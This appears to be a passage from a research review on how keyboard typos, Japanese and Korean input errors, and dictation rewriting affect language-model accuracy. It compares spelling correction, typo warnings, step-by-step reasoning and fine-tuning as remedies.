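Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on five kinds of task, with keyboard-based typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. They did not add typos to numbers, because changing a number would change the right answer.

At the 10% rate, the models further trained to follow instructions typically lost 4% to 10% of their score. In the Gemma family, the loss shrank from 9.9% for the model with one billion parameters to 3.7% for the one with 12 billion. Size did not help as consistently in the Qwen family, where the losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

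The task and language also mattered. At the 10% rate, Qwen's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed, but accuracy in maths fell more. Gemma scored slightly higher with English typos than without them, probably by chance, but its score fell by 11.9% in Russian. Qwen's score fell by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared how different typing errors affect five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average relative change in accuracy over six English tests, including maths, science and programming.

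| Typing error | Change in accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| A random letter replaces the right one | −5.9 |
| A neighbouring key replaces the right one | −5.0 |
| Two adjacent letters change places | −2.8 |
| A neighbouring key is pressed as well as the right one | −2.1 |
| A letter appears twice | −1.4 |
| A space is missing | −0.9 |

Of the six types of error, the two most harmful remove an original letter, while the other four keep them all. The difference in harm grows as more characters are changed. When edits changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or repeating them lowered it by 2.4. Language models therefore already handle swapped inner letters fairly well, and these are the typos that a semi-character recogniser repairs most easily.

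Accuracy stayed about level until typos affected roughly 12% of the words, then fell quickly. Several typos in one word did more harm than the same number spread across several words, because a reader can often guess a word with one typo but not a word with three. Three typos in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one typo in each of 50%.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They misspelled 5% of the words in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with one typo per word. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano.

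These losses are hard to reconcile with the results of Hu and colleagues, who also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found little harm at such low rates. The studies used different questions and typo programs, which may explain part of the gap. Oddly, GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when typos affected 5% of the words, but only another 6.1 when they affected 75%. Typos did somewhat less damage when Suresh and colleagues used a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that the models might have seen in training.

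### Typos in Japanese and Korean

In some languages, software converts keystrokes into other characters, which can turn a small typing error into a larger one. For example, a Japanese user types "sanka" in Latin letters to get the characters for "participation". Typing "sanak" instead produces two unrelated characters followed by a stray k. A corrector that receives only the final text has to infer which keys the user pressed.

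In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) reproduced these errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models. Average accuracy was 60.9% on correct text, 56.2% with swapped keys and 54.2% with wrong keys.

Replacing a word with another that has the same pronunciation hardly affected accuracy, which was still 60.5%. In one question, the Japanese word for "currently" became its homophone, "original sin", and the model still answered correctly. Full-width letters also made no real difference, although they severely impaired the English classifier Laya. The Japanese test converted only Latin letters and digits, which often appear in full-width form in Japanese text.

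*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* compares artificial typos with a record of about 730,000 real input errors. Missing spaces were the most common type, occurring in half of the errors, but they lowered the four main models' accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Errors that break a syllable block into loose letters did much more harm but were less common. A test that gives every type of typo equal weight can therefore overstate the harm to ordinary users.

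### Correcting the prompt, warning the model or letting it reason

The Korean study also compared five ways of handling misspelled exam questions. With the standard prompt, the model must give the answer letter at once. A second prompt adds a warning that the question may contain typos. In the correction method, the grammar corrector KoGEC rewrites the question before the model receives it. In the reasoning method, the model must work through every question step by step.

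The last method applies the typo-aware reasoning mentioned earlier only to flagged questions. A simple classifier flags them by estimating the probability of a typo from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the question. The other questions get the standard prompt.

The next table shows accuracy averaged across the four models. The misspelled column covers the four kinds of typo that alter letters, at rates from 5% to 25% of syllables.

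| Method | Correct questions, % | Misspelled questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 47.3 | 44.1 |
| Warning about typos | 47.6 | 44.0 |
| Correction first | 47.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning on every question | 51.4 | 47.5 |
| Reasoning on flagged questions | 47.5 | 46.6 |

Correcting the question first slightly lowered accuracy on misspelled questions, and the warning made no difference. KoGEC fixed some simple typos but left others uncorrected, especially when the typo produced another valid syllable. It also turned badly damaged questions into fluent ones with a different meaning. For example, it changed a question about "accounting information" into one about "information".

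Reasoning gave the best results, but it did not make the models less sensitive to typos. It raised accuracy by 4.1 points on correctly spelled questions and 3.4 on misspelled ones, so the gap between the two grew slightly. The gain came mainly from the models getting better at exam questions in general. If most questions are correctly spelled, reasoning on all of them gives much higher overall accuracy than reasoning only on the flagged ones.

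Sending only flagged questions to the reasoning prompt produced about 37% less output than using it on every question and kept most of the gain on misspelled questions. It did better than sending the same number of randomly chosen questions, by up to 2.3 points at the highest typo rate, but there was almost no difference at the lowest rate, and ordinary users make few typos. The classifier needs access to the model's activations, so customers who use a model only through a company's online service cannot add it themselves.

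The pattern was similar on Korean maths problems, where reasoning again helped most. KoGEC failed completely on these problems, returning empty or endlessly repeating text even when they were spelled correctly. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the warning lowered accuracy on correctly spelled problems from 34.0% to 18.0%.

KoGEC is a grammar corrector, and a tool designed for these typos could do better. But the dictionary corrector in the earlier English test did not improve the answers either.

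Hu and colleagues found a stronger benefit from reasoning. They tested Qwen3-8B on 164 English maths problems with its built-in reasoning off and on. Replacing letters at random lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning and made no measurable difference with it. Replacing letters with neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with it. Unlike the Korean models, Qwen3-8B became less sensitive to typos when it reasoned, though this was one model on a small set of problems.

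Other reasoning models still lost accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 70.8% to 61.5% on the Japanese questions with wrong keys. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost almost five points on MMLU, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

### Fine-tuning on noisy prompts

The available fine-tuning results come mostly from speech and don't include a spelling corrector for comparison. Hu and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer conversational, speech-like questions as well as it answers written ones. They trained a small set of added weights, using the model's own correct answers to the written questions as targets.

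Strong training raised accuracy on conversational questions from 57.2% to 58.3% but lowered it on written ones from 60.9% to 58.0%. Gentler training kept accuracy on written questions at 60.3% but did not help with conversational ones. These results concern rephrased sentences full of hesitations, so they do not show that gentler training would fail on typos.

Suresh and colleagues got a better result with the same model on passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. They used 5,000 pairs of faulty transcripts and correct passages to train the model to process each transcript more like the correct passage. The share of exact answers to questions about the faulty transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%.

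Accuracy on the correct passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap between correct and faulty text narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the improvement from training therefore had little to do with tolerating errors.

Their one experiment with fine-tuning on typos used a very small GPT-2 model trained only on simple stories. A language model trained on misspelled text may also learn to write misspelled text, so they left the typos out of the loss, and the model learned to read typos without learning to produce them. It learned slightly more from the examples least like its original training data, as judged by its internal activity, than from more familiar ones.

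### Code, names and quoted text

Correcting a prompt is riskier than correcting a film review, because prompts often contain text that the model must use exactly as written. If a programmer asks about a variable called "recieve_data", a corrector that changes the spelling makes the question refer to a variable that does not exist. If a user asks a chatbot to find the typos in a paragraph, a corrector removes them before the chatbot receives it. A corrector can also change unusual names by mistake.

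Quoted speech can also depend on non-standard spelling. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of a novel with a character who speaks in dialect. A translator may want to give the character a similar dialect in the other language, but a spelling corrector would remove the spellings that mark the original dialect.

When dictation software uses a language model to tidy a request, the changes can make the answers less accurate. Hu and colleagues had one language model turn written questions into conversational speech, then had two models tighten the wording while keeping the order of the clauses. The conversational versions lowered average accuracy by 7.4%. Tightening them gave little or no benefit, with losses of 7.0% and 8.1%. Compressing the questions into a concise textbook style raised the loss to 24.1%.

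Accuracy also fell on a test of writing short Python functions, by 6.2 points with the conversational versions and by 6.3 and 11.0 points after the two models had tightened them. The code was protected, so the rewriting changed only the description of what each function should do. A corrector that could also change the code would have more ways to cause errors.

Keyboard typos in the same descriptions lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points, so for programming requests, leaving a few typos in place may be safer than having another model rewrite the text.
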